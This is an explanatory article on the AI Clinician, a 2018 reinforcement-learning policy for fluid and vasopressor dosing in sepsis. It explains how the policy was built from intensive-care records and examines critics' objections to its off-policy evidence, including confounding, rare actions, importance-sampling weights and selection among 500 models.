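# The AI Clinician for sepsis and the dispute over its reinforcement-learning evidence

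## Sepsis treatment and learning from intensive-care records

The AI Clinician is a policy, or rule that matches treatments to patients' conditions, for dosing intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in adults with sepsis. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, led from Imperial College London, published it in *Nature Medicine* in October 2018. They derived it from past intensive-care records by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and reported that its estimated value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' decisions. Critics replied that the estimate rested on few patients, confounded data and artifacts of how the team had prepared the records.

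### Sepsis and septic shock

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's dysregulated response to infection, according to *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016). In *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021*, the GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators (2025) estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths in 2021, or 31.5% of all deaths worldwide. That count uses a broader definition than earlier estimates, and 2021 was a pandemic year; the same team estimated 14.1 million deaths for 2019.

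No single test confirms sepsis, so doctors and researchers identify it by its effect on the organs. They usually use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 each. The total ranges from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis if the score has risen by at least 2 points, an increase associated with about a 10% risk of dying in hospital. Before 2016, several definitions were in use at the same time, and reported death rates differed depending on the definition.

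Suppose a hypothetical 61-year-old woman weighing 70 kg has pneumonia. Her mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, is 57 mmHg, which scores 1 point. Poor oxygenation adds 2, a raised creatinine level (a sign of failing kidneys) adds 2, and a slightly low platelet count adds 1, so her SOFA score is 6. If a doctor gives her the vasopressor norepinephrine at 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute for an hour, her circulation score rises from 1 to 4 and her total to 9, even if she feels better and her pressure is back to normal, because the score counts treatment as a sign of illness. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) revised the thresholds and added newer forms of organ support, but the AI Clinician dates from when the original 1996 score was still unchanged.

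Septic shock is the most dangerous form of sepsis. Singer and colleagues identify it in patients who, after adequate fluid, still need a vasopressor to hold MAP at 65 mmHg or above and still have a blood lactate level above 2 mmol/L. Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. The woman with pneumonia does not yet meet this definition because she has not received fluid.

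### Fluids, vasopressors and the room for disagreement

Sepsis lowers blood pressure partly by leaving too little fluid in the circulation and partly by widening the blood vessels. Intravenous fluid makes up the shortage. Vasopressors narrow the vessels and make the heart contract more strongly, and they act almost at once (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). Neither treats the infection, which requires antibiotics and, where there is an abscess or a dead piece of bowel, surgery.

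Too little or too much of either treatment can do harm. With too little fluid or vasopressor, blood reaches the organs at too low a pressure and they begin to fail. Excess fluid seeps into the tissues, and Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues note in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) that organ dysfunction can follow well after the decision that led to it. Too much vasopressor can disturb the heart's rhythm and narrow vessels so far that the gut, fingers and toes lose their blood supply. Doctors can often choose between the two treatments, correcting a low MAP with either another litre of fluid or a higher dose of vasopressor.

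The right amounts of fluid and vasopressor are still partly unsettled. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues the international treatment guidelines, suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours when sepsis has impaired blood flow to the organs (low-certainty evidence). For the woman with pneumonia, that is 2.1 litres. It suggests adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low after the initial fluid (very low certainty). It recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg over higher targets (moderate certainty), with a range of 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or older (low certainty). If circulation is still poor after the first 30 mL per kilogram, it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, report the objection that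 a fixed starting volume ignores differences between patients and may overload some of them.

Before 2018, doctors had no firmer evidence to guide them, and their practice varied widely. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* that clinicians differed in, among other things, the amount and type of fluid they gave, when they started a vasopressor and what dose they used. Several factors may explain this. Few controlled trials had documented better outcomes from vasopressors. Patients differ in age, other illnesses and the source of infection, so a dose that suits one may be wrong for another. Doctors also get poor feedback, because a patient may die days after the decisions that contributed to the death, and good blood pressure in the meantime does not guarantee survival.

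Raghu and colleagues also wrote that different strategies had been shown to lead to extreme variations in mortality. The study they cited for this was observational, so sicker patients may simply have received different treatment. The variation still made learning from records attractive, because if doctors had treated similar patients differently, researchers might be able to tell from thousands of old charts which choices had worked better.

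### One patient as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning needs a description of the patient, a list of possible treatments and a measure of success. The description, called the state, summarizes the patient's condition at one moment. For the woman with pneumonia, it might contain her age, MAP, lactate, creatinine and several dozen other measurements. The action is what the doctor does next, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the coming four hours. She is then in a new state and the doctor chooses another action, and this repeats until she leaves intensive care or dies.

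The reward is a number for how desirable an outcome is. In the AI Clinician's main reward scheme, it is zero at every step except the last, where it is +100 for survival and −100 for death. A policy specifies an action for every state, or a probability for each possible action. Probabilities are the natural way to describe what real doctors did. In a given state, for example, 70% of them might have given fluid alone and 30% might have started a vasopressor. The clinicians' policy is the set of treatment probabilities estimated from the records.

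Adding up the rewards along one patient's course gives the return,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the average return that patients would have if doctors followed it. Gottesman and colleagues give a convenient conversion. With γ = 0.95, an average stay of 13 steps and a mortality of 21%, the average final reward is 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100 = 58. Discounting over 13 steps multiplies this by 0.95¹³, about 0.51, so the value is about 30. A value of 30 therefore does not mean that 30% of patients survive, and two values are comparable only if the discount factor and the length of stay are similar.

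To choose between treatments one needs the value of each action in each state, usually written Q(s, a). Suppose that, of past patients in the woman's state who received more fluid alone, 60% were in a stabler state four hours later and 40% in a worse one, and that these states have values of 70 and 10. The average is 46, and one step of discounting brings it to 43.7. Suppose that among those who received a vasopressor the split was 70 to 30. The same sum gives 52, or 49.4 after discounting, so the better policy starts the vasopressor. The values 70 and 10 come from the same calculation applied to the next states, and so on to the end of the stay. In general,

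Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum picks the best action a′ there. This is the Bellman equation. A policy that takes the action with the highest Q in every state is optimal, provided that the numbers fed into the equation are right.

States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argue that this is not restrictive in principle, because one can always put more of the patient's history into the state. In practice, somebody has to decide which history to include. If the state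 leaves out past fluid, the model treats a woman with a MAP of 57 who has already had three litres the same as one with that MAP who has had none, even though their situations differ.

### Why the learning has to be offline

Programs that master games by reinforcement learning play enormous numbers of rounds and occasionally try a random move, which does no harm if the move is bad. Doing the same with patients would mean occasionally giving a random dose of norepinephrine, which Jeter and colleagues call patently unethical. A hospital system therefore has to learn offline, from records of treatment that doctors chose for their own reasons. For sepsis, the usual source is MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital.

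Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, can find the best policy from data produced by a worse one, so the doctors' imperfect decisions are not in themselves a problem. But the mathematical guarantee holds only if the data repeatedly include every action in every state, and medical records do not. Doctors rarely leave a patient in deep shock untreated, for example, and the few cases where they do are unusual in other ways. The method has to extrapolate values for the missing combinations, and Riachi and colleagues describe earlier research in which the extrapolated values were too high. An untried treatment can then look better than a familiar one simply because the records contain no deaths among patients who received it.

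Testing the finished policy raises the same difficulty. Researchers who have only records must estimate how patients would have fared under treatment that most of them did not get, which is called off-policy evaluation. With a simulator, they could run the policy and count the survivors.

### Confounding

The transition frequencies in the woman's example came from patients whose doctors had chosen between the two treatments. If the doctors gave the vasopressor to the sicker patients, the comparison is unfair. This distortion, called confounding, arises when something, such as severity of illness, affects both the treatment and the outcome. The following invented figures, for 1,000 patients, show how large it can be.

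| | With vasopressor | Without vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
| Severely ill | 160 of 400 died (40%) | 50 of 100 died (50%) |
| All patients | 165 of 500 died (33%) | 90 of 500 died (18%) |

The drug helps in both groups: it halves mortality among the moderately ill and cuts it from 50% to 40% among the severely ill. Yet in the bottom row, 33% of treated patients died, against 18% of untreated patients, because four in five of the treated were severely ill. This can be corrected by comparing treated and untreated patients within each severity group, then averaging across the groups. Half of the 1,000 patients are in each group, so 22.5% would have died if all of them had received the drug, and 30% if none had. The drug therefore lowers mortality by 7.5 percentage points, although the raw figures suggest that it raises mortality by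 15.

A reinforcement-learning model can recover the drug's true benefit if its state separates moderately from severely ill patients, as the table's first two rows do. If the state groups them together, the model has only the combined result in the bottom row and learns to withhold a useful drug. The error can also make a treatment look better than it is, for instance where doctors stop a drug in patients they no longer expect to save.

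Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical check on the data can establish that the records include every confounder. People who know the disease have to make that judgement. A doctor at the bedside notices things, such as mottled skin or growing confusion, that may never reach the database in usable form. Even a recorded confounder is lost if the model's representation of the patient's state leaves it out. Adjusting for confounders is harder in sepsis because treatment decisions repeat. The vasopressor dose in one four-hour window changes the MAP that guides the dose in the next, and the SOFA score, an obvious measure of severity, is itself calculated partly from the vasopressor dose.

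### The 2017 forerunners

Before the AI Clinician, Raghu and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates Q, to the records of 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. In May 2017 they estimated that their policy could cut hospital mortality by up to 3.6% from a baseline of 13.7%. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) were more cautious that November in a second paper on the same patients, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They warned that their value estimates might be unreliable, that factors missing from their 48 variables could be confounders, and that doctors should perhaps not rely on the policy for patients with high SOFA scores, of whom the data included very few.

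## How the AI Clinician was built

The AI Clinician was built from the same Boston records as the 2017 systems, but without a neural network. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) sorted patients' conditions into a fixed list of states, counted what had followed each treatment in each state, and used the counts to calculate the best treatment for each state.

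### The patients and their records

MIMIC-III holds 61,532 intensive-care admissions from 2001 to 2012. The team identified sepsis patients as those with a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. An infection counted as suspected if doctors had prescribed antibiotics and sent a sample of body fluid to be cultured for microbes. The sample had to follow the antibiotic within 24 hours, or the antibiotic had to follow the sample within 72 hours. The earlier of the two events marked the onset of sepsis.

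Sepsis-3 requires a rise of 2 points in the SOFA score, so the team had to assume that every patient had started from zero. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine learning approaches to optimise the management of patients with sepsis*, Komorowski (2019) checked how much this assumption mattered. Subtracting the points due to known chronic disease would have removed only 135 of 17,898 patients. He also found that all but two patients with a suspected infection reached a SOFA score of 2, so in practice the cohort consists of intensive-care patients with a suspected infection.

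The team excluded patients under 18 and those whose records lacked either fluid intake or mortality data. They also excluded patients whose doctors had probably withdrawn treatment. Such patients are often on high doses of vasopressor when doctors stop it as futile, and a model trained on these decisions would learn from doctors who were no longer trying to save the patient. The records do not mark withdrawal reliably, so the team inferred it when a patient had received a vasopressor, was off it at the end of the data window and died within 24 hours of that point. Komorowski concedes that this rule probably misclassifies some patients, but after reading individual records he judged it better than the databases' own resuscitation codes.

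This left 17,083 admissions. The patients' average age was 64, about 35% received a vasopressor during the data window, and 18.9% died within 90 days.

For each admission, the team took up to 72 hours of data, from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and divided them into four-hour steps, at most 18 per patient. Each step has 48 variables, including age, weight, earlier illnesses, vital signs such as heart rate and mean arterial pressure, some two dozen laboratory values, ventilator settings, urine output, and the fluid and vasopressor given. Jeter and colleagues later objected to the four-hour step, which Komorowski describes as a compromise. Many blood tests are infrequent, so very short steps would mostly repeat old values, while day-long steps would miss sudden changes. He thought one or two hours would probably have worked equally well.

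When a time step had several readings of a variable, the team averaged them, or added them up for quantities such as urine output. When it had none, they carried the last reading forward, with a limit of 2 to 24 hours depending on the variable. That still left 16.5% of the values missing. They dropped variables with more than half their values missing and filled the other gaps from the most similar records. Subramanian and Killian later rebuilt the cohort code in Python as *mimic sepsis*. They checked their data against the original up to the gap-filling, which they describe as not reproducible and replaced with a different method.

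### States

The team grouped similar records with k-means clustering to keep the table of treatments to a manageable number of rows. Splitting each of the 45 continuous variables into just two levels, high and low, would have given 2⁴⁵ combinations, about 35 trillion, and nearly all of them would have contained no patients.

The method puts the variables on a common scale and treats each four-hour record as a point in a space with one dimension per variable. It places 750 centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each of the 750 clusters is one state of the model. Discharge and death are two additional end states, bringing the total to 752 states.

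The choice of 750 states was a judgement. A dozen states would be too few to capture mild changes in a patient's condition, while thousands would leave most states with too few records to learn from. Komorowski writes that 750 minimized two standard statistical criteria for choosing the number of clusters, but his plot shows one minimum at about 2,000 clusters and the other at 400 to 500. With 750 states, the median state had 226 records in the training data.

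The clustering gives every variable the same weight, although, as Komorowski points out, a doctor would say that MAP matters more than magnesium in judging how sick someone is. Some states therefore mix patients of quite different severity, which brings back the confounding problem even though the database contains the variables that would separate them. The fluid given in the current four hours is part of the action, but it is also one of the variables that define the state. When Komorowski deleted half the values of each variable in turn in the eRI, the Philips database of many US hospitals on which the team later tested the policy, only total fluid output had a larger effect on which state a record fell into.

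State assignment was also sensitive to missing data. Deleting a random 10% of eRI values moved 28% of the records to a different state.

The team acknowledged that the Markov assumption was an approximation, because recorded measurements only partly capture a patient's true condition. They tested it by looking at how long patients stayed in each state. If the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on the time already spent there, these durations follow an exponential curve. The durations fit such a curve closely (median correlation 0.97). But according to Komorowski's description of the test, he obtained them by simulating patients from the model's own transition probabilities. Such a simulation produces the exponential pattern regardless of what the real patients did, so the test is weak evidence for the assumption.

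### Actions and reward

The team modelled only fluids and vasopressors, because adding antibiotics, ventilation or dialysis would have required far more data. For each four-hour step, they took the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. They converted the different vasopressors to the equivalent dose of norepinephrine and adjusted fluid volumes for the concentration of the fluid. A dose of zero formed the first level of each treatment, and the team split the remaining doses at their quartiles to make four more. Komorowski gives these values:

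| Level | Fluid, mL in 4 hours (median) | Share of steps | Vasopressor, µg/kg/min (median) | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 23.3% | 0 | 83.1% |
| 2 | up to 50 (30) | 18.5% | up to 0.08 (0.04) | 4.1% |
| 3 | 50–180 (85) | 19.8% | 0.08–0.22 (0.13) | 4.4% |
| 4 | 180–530 (320) | 19.2% | 0.22–0.45 (0.27) | 3.9% |
| 5 | over 530 (946) | 19.2% | over 0.45 (0.68) | 4.5% |

Five levels of each treatment make 25 possible actions. The woman with pneumonia, on norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min, would be at vasopressor level 3. The 2.1 litres of fluid that the guidelines suggest for her would be at fluid level 5, which covers all volumes above 530 mL. The AI Clinician recommends the median of the chosen level, so the most fluid it can recommend for four hours is 946 mL, less than half of her guideline volume.

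The team gave a reward only at the end of each patient's record, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. For the main model, survival meant being alive at 90 days. The team decided against smaller rewards along the way, such as for restoring blood pressure or clearing lactate, because nobody knows the right targets for an individual patient. Trials had found no difference in mortality between different blood pressure targets in sepsis, and improvements in short-term measures such as urine output had sometimes coincided with worse survival. Jeter and colleagues later disputed the decision to omit these smaller rewards too.

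The researchers set the discount factor at 0.99 so that a late death would count almost as much as an early one. With this factor, 83% of the final reward remains after 18 steps, compared with 40% for a factor of 0.95.

The model's reward is assigned at 90 days, but its data stop 48 hours after onset. If a patient is gravely ill at the last recorded step and then recovers over several weeks, the model credits the full +100 to whatever the doctors did in that step. Komorowski acknowledges this flaw, since the last action probably had little effect on the outcome. Likewise, if a patient looks well at 48 hours and dies a month later, the last action receives the full penalty.

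With these definitions, a patient's stay becomes a short list of states, actions and rewards. In one example from Komorowski, the patient spent two steps in state 116 and then passed through states 709, 313 and 191. The doctors gave up to 50 mL of fluid in the first step and the same level of fluid with a vasopressor at level 3 in the second. They gave 50 to 180 mL of fluid without a vasopressor in the third and fourth steps, and neither in the fifth. The patient died, so the list ends with a reward of −100.

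### Transition probabilities

The team randomly chose 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions, 13,666 in all, to build the model. From these they estimated how likely each treatment was to lead from one state to another:

P(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times doctors gave treatment a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times the patient was in state s′ four hours later. If doctors gave a treatment 40 times in state 116, and the patient was in state 709 four hours later in 10 of those cases, the estimated probability of that transition is 25%.

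A typical state has 226 records for 25 treatments, an average of about nine each, but doctors did not use the treatments evenly. Of the 18,800 possible pairs of a state and a treatment, 13,626 never occurred in the training data and another 1,643 occurred once.

Rare pairs are dangerous because the next stage of the calculation searches for the highest value, and an unusual treatment given to a single patient who survived would score higher than one that saved 70 patients out of 100. Komorowski calls this the "dirty gridworld" problem, after the grid puzzles on which researchers test reinforcement learning. In a clean grid, each move leads only to a neighbouring square. A few errors or freak events in the data create shortcuts from almost anywhere to the goal, and the program learns to take them.

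The team dealt with this by dropping what the paper calls transitions if they had occurred fewer than five times (five or fewer, according to Komorowski's thesis). Komorowski's totals are counts of state–treatment pairs, however, so in effect the rule stopped the AI Clinician from choosing a treatment in any state where doctors had rarely given it. The team presented this as a safety measure because it ruled out advice with almost no precedent.

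Komorowski's figures conflict on how many options remained. In one place he writes that the rule removed 1,410 of the 5,174 pairs that had occurred, which would leave about five treatments per state. But the rule should have removed at least the 1,643 pairs that occurred only once. He also reports that 65.8% of the observed pairs occurred five times or fewer. Removing all of those would leave only two or three treatments per state.

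The restriction also left the policy free to recommend treatments that doctors rarely chose. In a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less. In a state with 226 records, 5% is about 11 records, which is weak evidence that a treatment is the best.

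The same reply describes how the team checked the transition probabilities by simulating 2.5 million patients who received the doctors' usual mix of treatments. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation, against 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.5 steps, against 14.4. (The team does not explain why this mortality is higher than the 18.9% it had reported for the whole cohort.) The match suggests that the model reproduces average outcomes under the treatment patients actually received, but it cannot show whether the model correctly predicts outcomes under different treatment.

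### Finding the best treatment in each state

The team then used policy iteration, a standard method that starts with an arbitrary policy and improves it in rounds. Each round begins by working out the value of every state under the current policy, π, from this form of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ π(s, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The first sum is over the treatments, each weighted by the probability π(s, a) that the policy chooses it, and the second is over the states that may follow. R(s′) is the reward for arriving in state s′. In each state, the method then switches to the treatment with the highest value, assuming that the old policy continues afterwards. When no switch improves the result, the policy is optimal for the model.

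A toy model with two treatments and two states, low blood pressure and restored blood pressure, illustrates one round. Its invented figures give the chance of each result four hours later.

| State and treatment | Low pressure | Restored pressure | Discharged alive | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, fluid alone | 30% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Low, vasopressor | 20% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Restored, fluid alone | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
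| Restored, vasopressor | 20% | 0% | 70% | 10% |

Let the first policy be fluid alone in both states. The Bellman equation then gives two equations with two unknowns:

V(low) = 0.99 × [0.3 V(low) + 0.5 V(restored)] − 0.2 × 100

V(restored) = 0.99 × 0.2 V(low) + 0.8 × 100

Their solution is V(low) = 32.4 and V(restored) = 86.4. When pressure is low, giving the vasopressor for one step has a value of 0.99 × (0.2 × 32.4 + 0.7 × 86.4) − 10 = 56.3. This is well above the 32.4 for fluid alone, so the policy switches to the vasopressor in that state. When pressure is restored, giving the vasopressor for one step has a value of 0.99 × 0.2 × 32.4 + 70 − 10 = 66.4. This is below 86.4, so the policy stays with fluid alone.

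In the second round, evaluating the new policy in the same way gives values of 68.4 for low pressure and 93.5 for restored pressure. The value of restored pressure has risen by 7 points, although its treatment is the same, because patients who relapse now get better care. Switching treatments again would not raise either value, so the calculation ends.

If the last row of the toy model's table came from only three patients, and all three had gone home, the vasopressor would have a value of 100 in the restored state. Without the restriction on rare treatments, the policy would then recommend it for every patient whose blood pressure was already back to normal.

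The AI Clinician runs the same calculation over 750 states and whichever of the 25 treatments remain in each. Komorowski also tried a method that learns from simulated patients, which produced the same policy but took about 1,000 times as long. The clusters vary with the choice of training patients, so the Matlab code on Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* page builds 500 such models and keeps one.

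To put the doctors' treatment on the same scale, the team used temporal-difference learning, which needs no transition probabilities. It replays the record of a randomly chosen patient and adjusts the value of each treatment slightly towards what followed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [r + 0.99 Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

If a treatment has a current value of 40 and the next state and treatment in the record have a value of 60, the new value is 40 + 0.1 × (0.99 × 60 − 40), or about 41.9. The team repeated this update for 500,000 randomly drawn patient records, and by then the values had settled.

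### What the policy recommended

The finished policy is a list of 750 entries, one pair of doses for each state. To advise on the woman with pneumonia, the program would convert her measurements to the common scale, find the nearest of the 750 cluster centres and look up its entry. If the entry were level 3 for both treatments, the program would recommend 85 mL of fluid over four hours and norepinephrine at 0.13 µg/kg/min. The earlier course of her illness would affect the advice only through variables that reflect it, such as her fluid balance since admission.

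The team applied the policy to 79,073 admissions in the eRI and compared its recommendations with what the doctors had done. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. The vasopressor dose that patients received was within 0.02 µg/kg/min or 10% of the recommended dose, whichever was smaller, 58% of the time. Most patients were not on a vasopressor at any given moment, so much of this agreement probably comes from time steps when the doctors gave none and the policy recommended none. For fluids, the doctors came within 10 mL per hour or 10% of the recommended amount about 36% of the time.

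When the doctors' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower 75% of the time. Among patients who received less than the policy recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min, close to the whole dose that the woman with pneumonia was getting. The doctors gave more fluid than the policy recommended about as often as they gave less.

Patients in the eRI received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI policy. In at least one four-hour step in eight, therefore, a patient would have received a vasopressor under the policy when the doctors gave none. Most of the extra vasopressor was at low doses. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues point out that most patients for whom the policy recommended a vasopressor should have received less than 0.22 µg/kg/min, and that the advice covered sepsis of any severity, including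 patients who were not in shock. They saw this use of vasopressors as a way to avoid the harm of large fluid volumes.

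## The evidence the 2018 paper offered

When Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician online on 22 October 2018, nobody had treated a patient on its advice. All their evidence came from the records of patients whose doctors had chosen the doses themselves. The team used off-policy evaluation to estimate the AI policy's value from these records, and checked whether patients had died less often when their doses were close to the recommended ones.

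### Weighting the recorded patients

The team could have calculated a policy's value from their own transition probabilities. Such estimates vary little from one sample of patients to the next, but they carry over any error in the probabilities, and the team had already used those probabilities in policy iteration to find the treatments that looked best. They chose weighted importance sampling (WIS) instead, which uses the outcomes of real patients and gives most weight to those whose recorded treatment matches the policy under test.

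For a single decision, this works like weighting an opinion poll. If doctors gave a vasopressor to 20% of the patients in some state, and the policy under test always gives one, then each treated patient represents five patients and gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, while untreated patients get a weight of zero.

For a longer stay, the weight is a product of such ratios. This follows from the probability of a patient's whole course, which under a policy π is

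P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

where s₁ is the state at the first step, a₁ is the treatment given there, and so on. The P factors describe how patients start out and how they respond to treatment, and they are the same whichever policy chose the treatment. Dividing the probability of the course under the AI policy by its probability under the clinicians' policy cancels them and leaves

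w = [π_AI(a₁ | s₁) / π_C(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_AI(a₂ | s₂) / π_C(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π_AI(a_T | s_T) / π_C(a_T | s_T)]

where π_AI is the AI policy, π_C is the clinicians' policy and T is the number of steps. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns, R:

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The P factors cancel only if the state includes every confounder, so the weights cannot correct for signs that doctors acted on but the state omits.

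The finished AI policy recommends a single treatment in each state, giving it a probability of 1 and the other 24 a probability of 0. If the doctors departed from the policy even once, the whole product would be zero and the patient would drop out of the estimate. Few patients would remain after a stay of up to 18 steps. The team therefore evaluated a softened version of the policy, which takes the recommended treatment 99% of the time and splits the other 1% among the remaining 24, about 0.04% each. This keeps every patient in the estimate, though many have a weight close to zero.

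An invented example shows how unequal the weights become. Patients A and B each stay for three steps. At every step, doctors in the records had chosen the recommended treatment 30% of the time. Patient A received it at all three steps. Patient B received it at steps 1 and 3, but at step 2 the doctor chose another treatment, which doctors had used 50% of the time in that state.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Weight |
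|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.99/0.30 = 3.3 | 0.99/0.30 = 3.3 | 0.99/0.30 = 3.3 | 35.9 |
| Patient B | 0.99/0.30 = 3.3 | 0.000417/0.50 = 0.00083 | 0.99/0.30 = 3.3 | 0.0091 |

Patient A's weight is 3,960 times Patient B's. If A survived and B died, their discounted returns are +98 and −98, which average to zero, but the WIS estimate is 97.96. If A died and B survived, the estimate is −97.96. A second departure from the recommendations would divide B's weight by 3,960 again.

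Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of possible returns. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead, and here it would give a value of about 1,761 on a scale that ends at 100. But the weighted form is biased in small samples. With only one patient in the records, the weight would cancel out and the estimate would equal that patient's return, whatever policy was being evaluated. The team acknowledged this bias, which shrinks as the number of patients grows, and warned that the confidence intervals might be biased too.

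### One model out of 500

The team trained each of the 500 models on a new random 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions and estimated its policy's value on the remaining 20%, or 3,417 admissions. They recalculated each value many times on resampled patients to see how much it varied, and set its 95% lower bound at a level that about 95% of these estimates exceeded. They kept the model whose AI policy had the highest lower bound. This rule favours policies that do well consistently, because a high but unstable estimate has a low bound.

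After only a few models, the best lower bound for an AI policy was higher than the highest upper bound for the clinicians' policy. The team described a higher value for the AI policy as "guaranteed", within the accepted risk. *Core_Visualize.py*, from a third-party Python version of the team's Matlab code, plots the highest value so far for each bound, so neither line can fall as the number of models grows. Using the highest upper bound for the clinicians makes the comparison harder for the AI policy, but the AI line rises partly because each new model is another chance at a higher result.

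Choosing the policy with the highest of many noisy estimates overstates how good that policy is. If all 500 policies were equally good and chance errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate would still be about 15 points above the average. Each model also had its own validation patients, so a policy could score highest because those patients happened to suit it.

The resampling may also have made the bounds too narrow. A standard bootstrap draws patients with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original. In *reinforcement_learning_mp.py*, another file from the Python version, each resample is a random subset of about 25,000 patients, or 75% of them if the database is smaller. Subsets that each contain three quarters of the same 3,417 patients overlap heavily, so for a simple average, their estimates would spread only about 58% as widely as those from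 a standard bootstrap. If the Python version follows the original here, the lower bounds used to choose the model would have been too high.

For comparison, the team scored a policy of random doses and the zero-drug policy, which gives neither fluids nor vasopressors. In most of the 500 models, the zero-drug policy scored higher than the clinicians' policy. Jeter and colleagues later argued with the team over this result.

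### The test on other hospitals

The team tested the selected policy on new patients from the eRI database, which removes the advantage the policy gained from selection. The database holds more than 3.3 million admissions from 2003 to 2016 in 459 intensive-care units. The team dropped 331 units because their records of fluids or vasopressors were too sparse, typically fewer than six entries per patient per day. This left 79,073 admissions in 128 units. These patients were about as old as the Boston patients (65.0 years on average, against 64.4) and had a slightly lower initial SOFA score (6.4, against 7.2), but more of them died in hospital (16.4%, against 11.3%). The eRI does not record 90-day mortality, so the team used death in hospital as the outcome.

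Across 2,000 resamples, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7) and 56.9 for the clinicians' policy (54.7 to 58.8). This gap of nearly 28 points is the paper's main result and the basis for Komorowski and colleagues' claim that the value of the AI Clinician's treatment is "on average reliably higher" than that of doctors.

The model was chosen without data from the eRI patients, so the gap cannot come from picking the best of 500 models. It can still come from problems that both databases share. Doctors in the 128 units presumably also gave more vasopressor to sicker patients, and the WIS weights are just as uneven in the eRI data.

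The two medians also come from different methods. The script *reinforcement_learning_mp.py* estimates the clinicians' value with temporal-difference learning and the AI policy's value with weighted importance sampling (WIS). Part of any gap between the medians could therefore be due to the difference in methods.

The databases date a laboratory result to when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician could use results that doctors did not yet have. To check whether this made the comparison unfair, the team also moved the slower tests four hours later in the eRI. The AI policy's value was then 85.1 (interquartile range 85.1 to 86.0), not a significant change, so early access to laboratory results does not explain its advantage.

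### What a value of 84.5 would mean

The team did not convert the values into death rates, but a rough calculation is possible. The paper's formula does not discount the first step, so a survivor with 18 steps has a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. *reinforcement_learning_mp.py* uses the same discounting. If every patient stayed for 18 steps, even a policy with no deaths could not reach a value of 84.5.

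Shorter stays give survivors a higher return, so the same value is compatible with some deaths. Gottesman and colleagues convert a mortality of m to a value of (1 − 2m) × S, where S is a survivor's return. The table solves this for m. Its middle row uses the average of 14.4 steps that Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2019 for the data behind their model, and its last row applies no discounting.

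| Assumed length of stay | Return of a survivor | Mortality implied by 56.9 (clinicians) | Mortality implied by 84.5 (AI policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 steps | 84.3 | 16.2% | None |
| 14.4 steps | 87.4 | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| No discounting | 100 | 21.6% | 7.8% |

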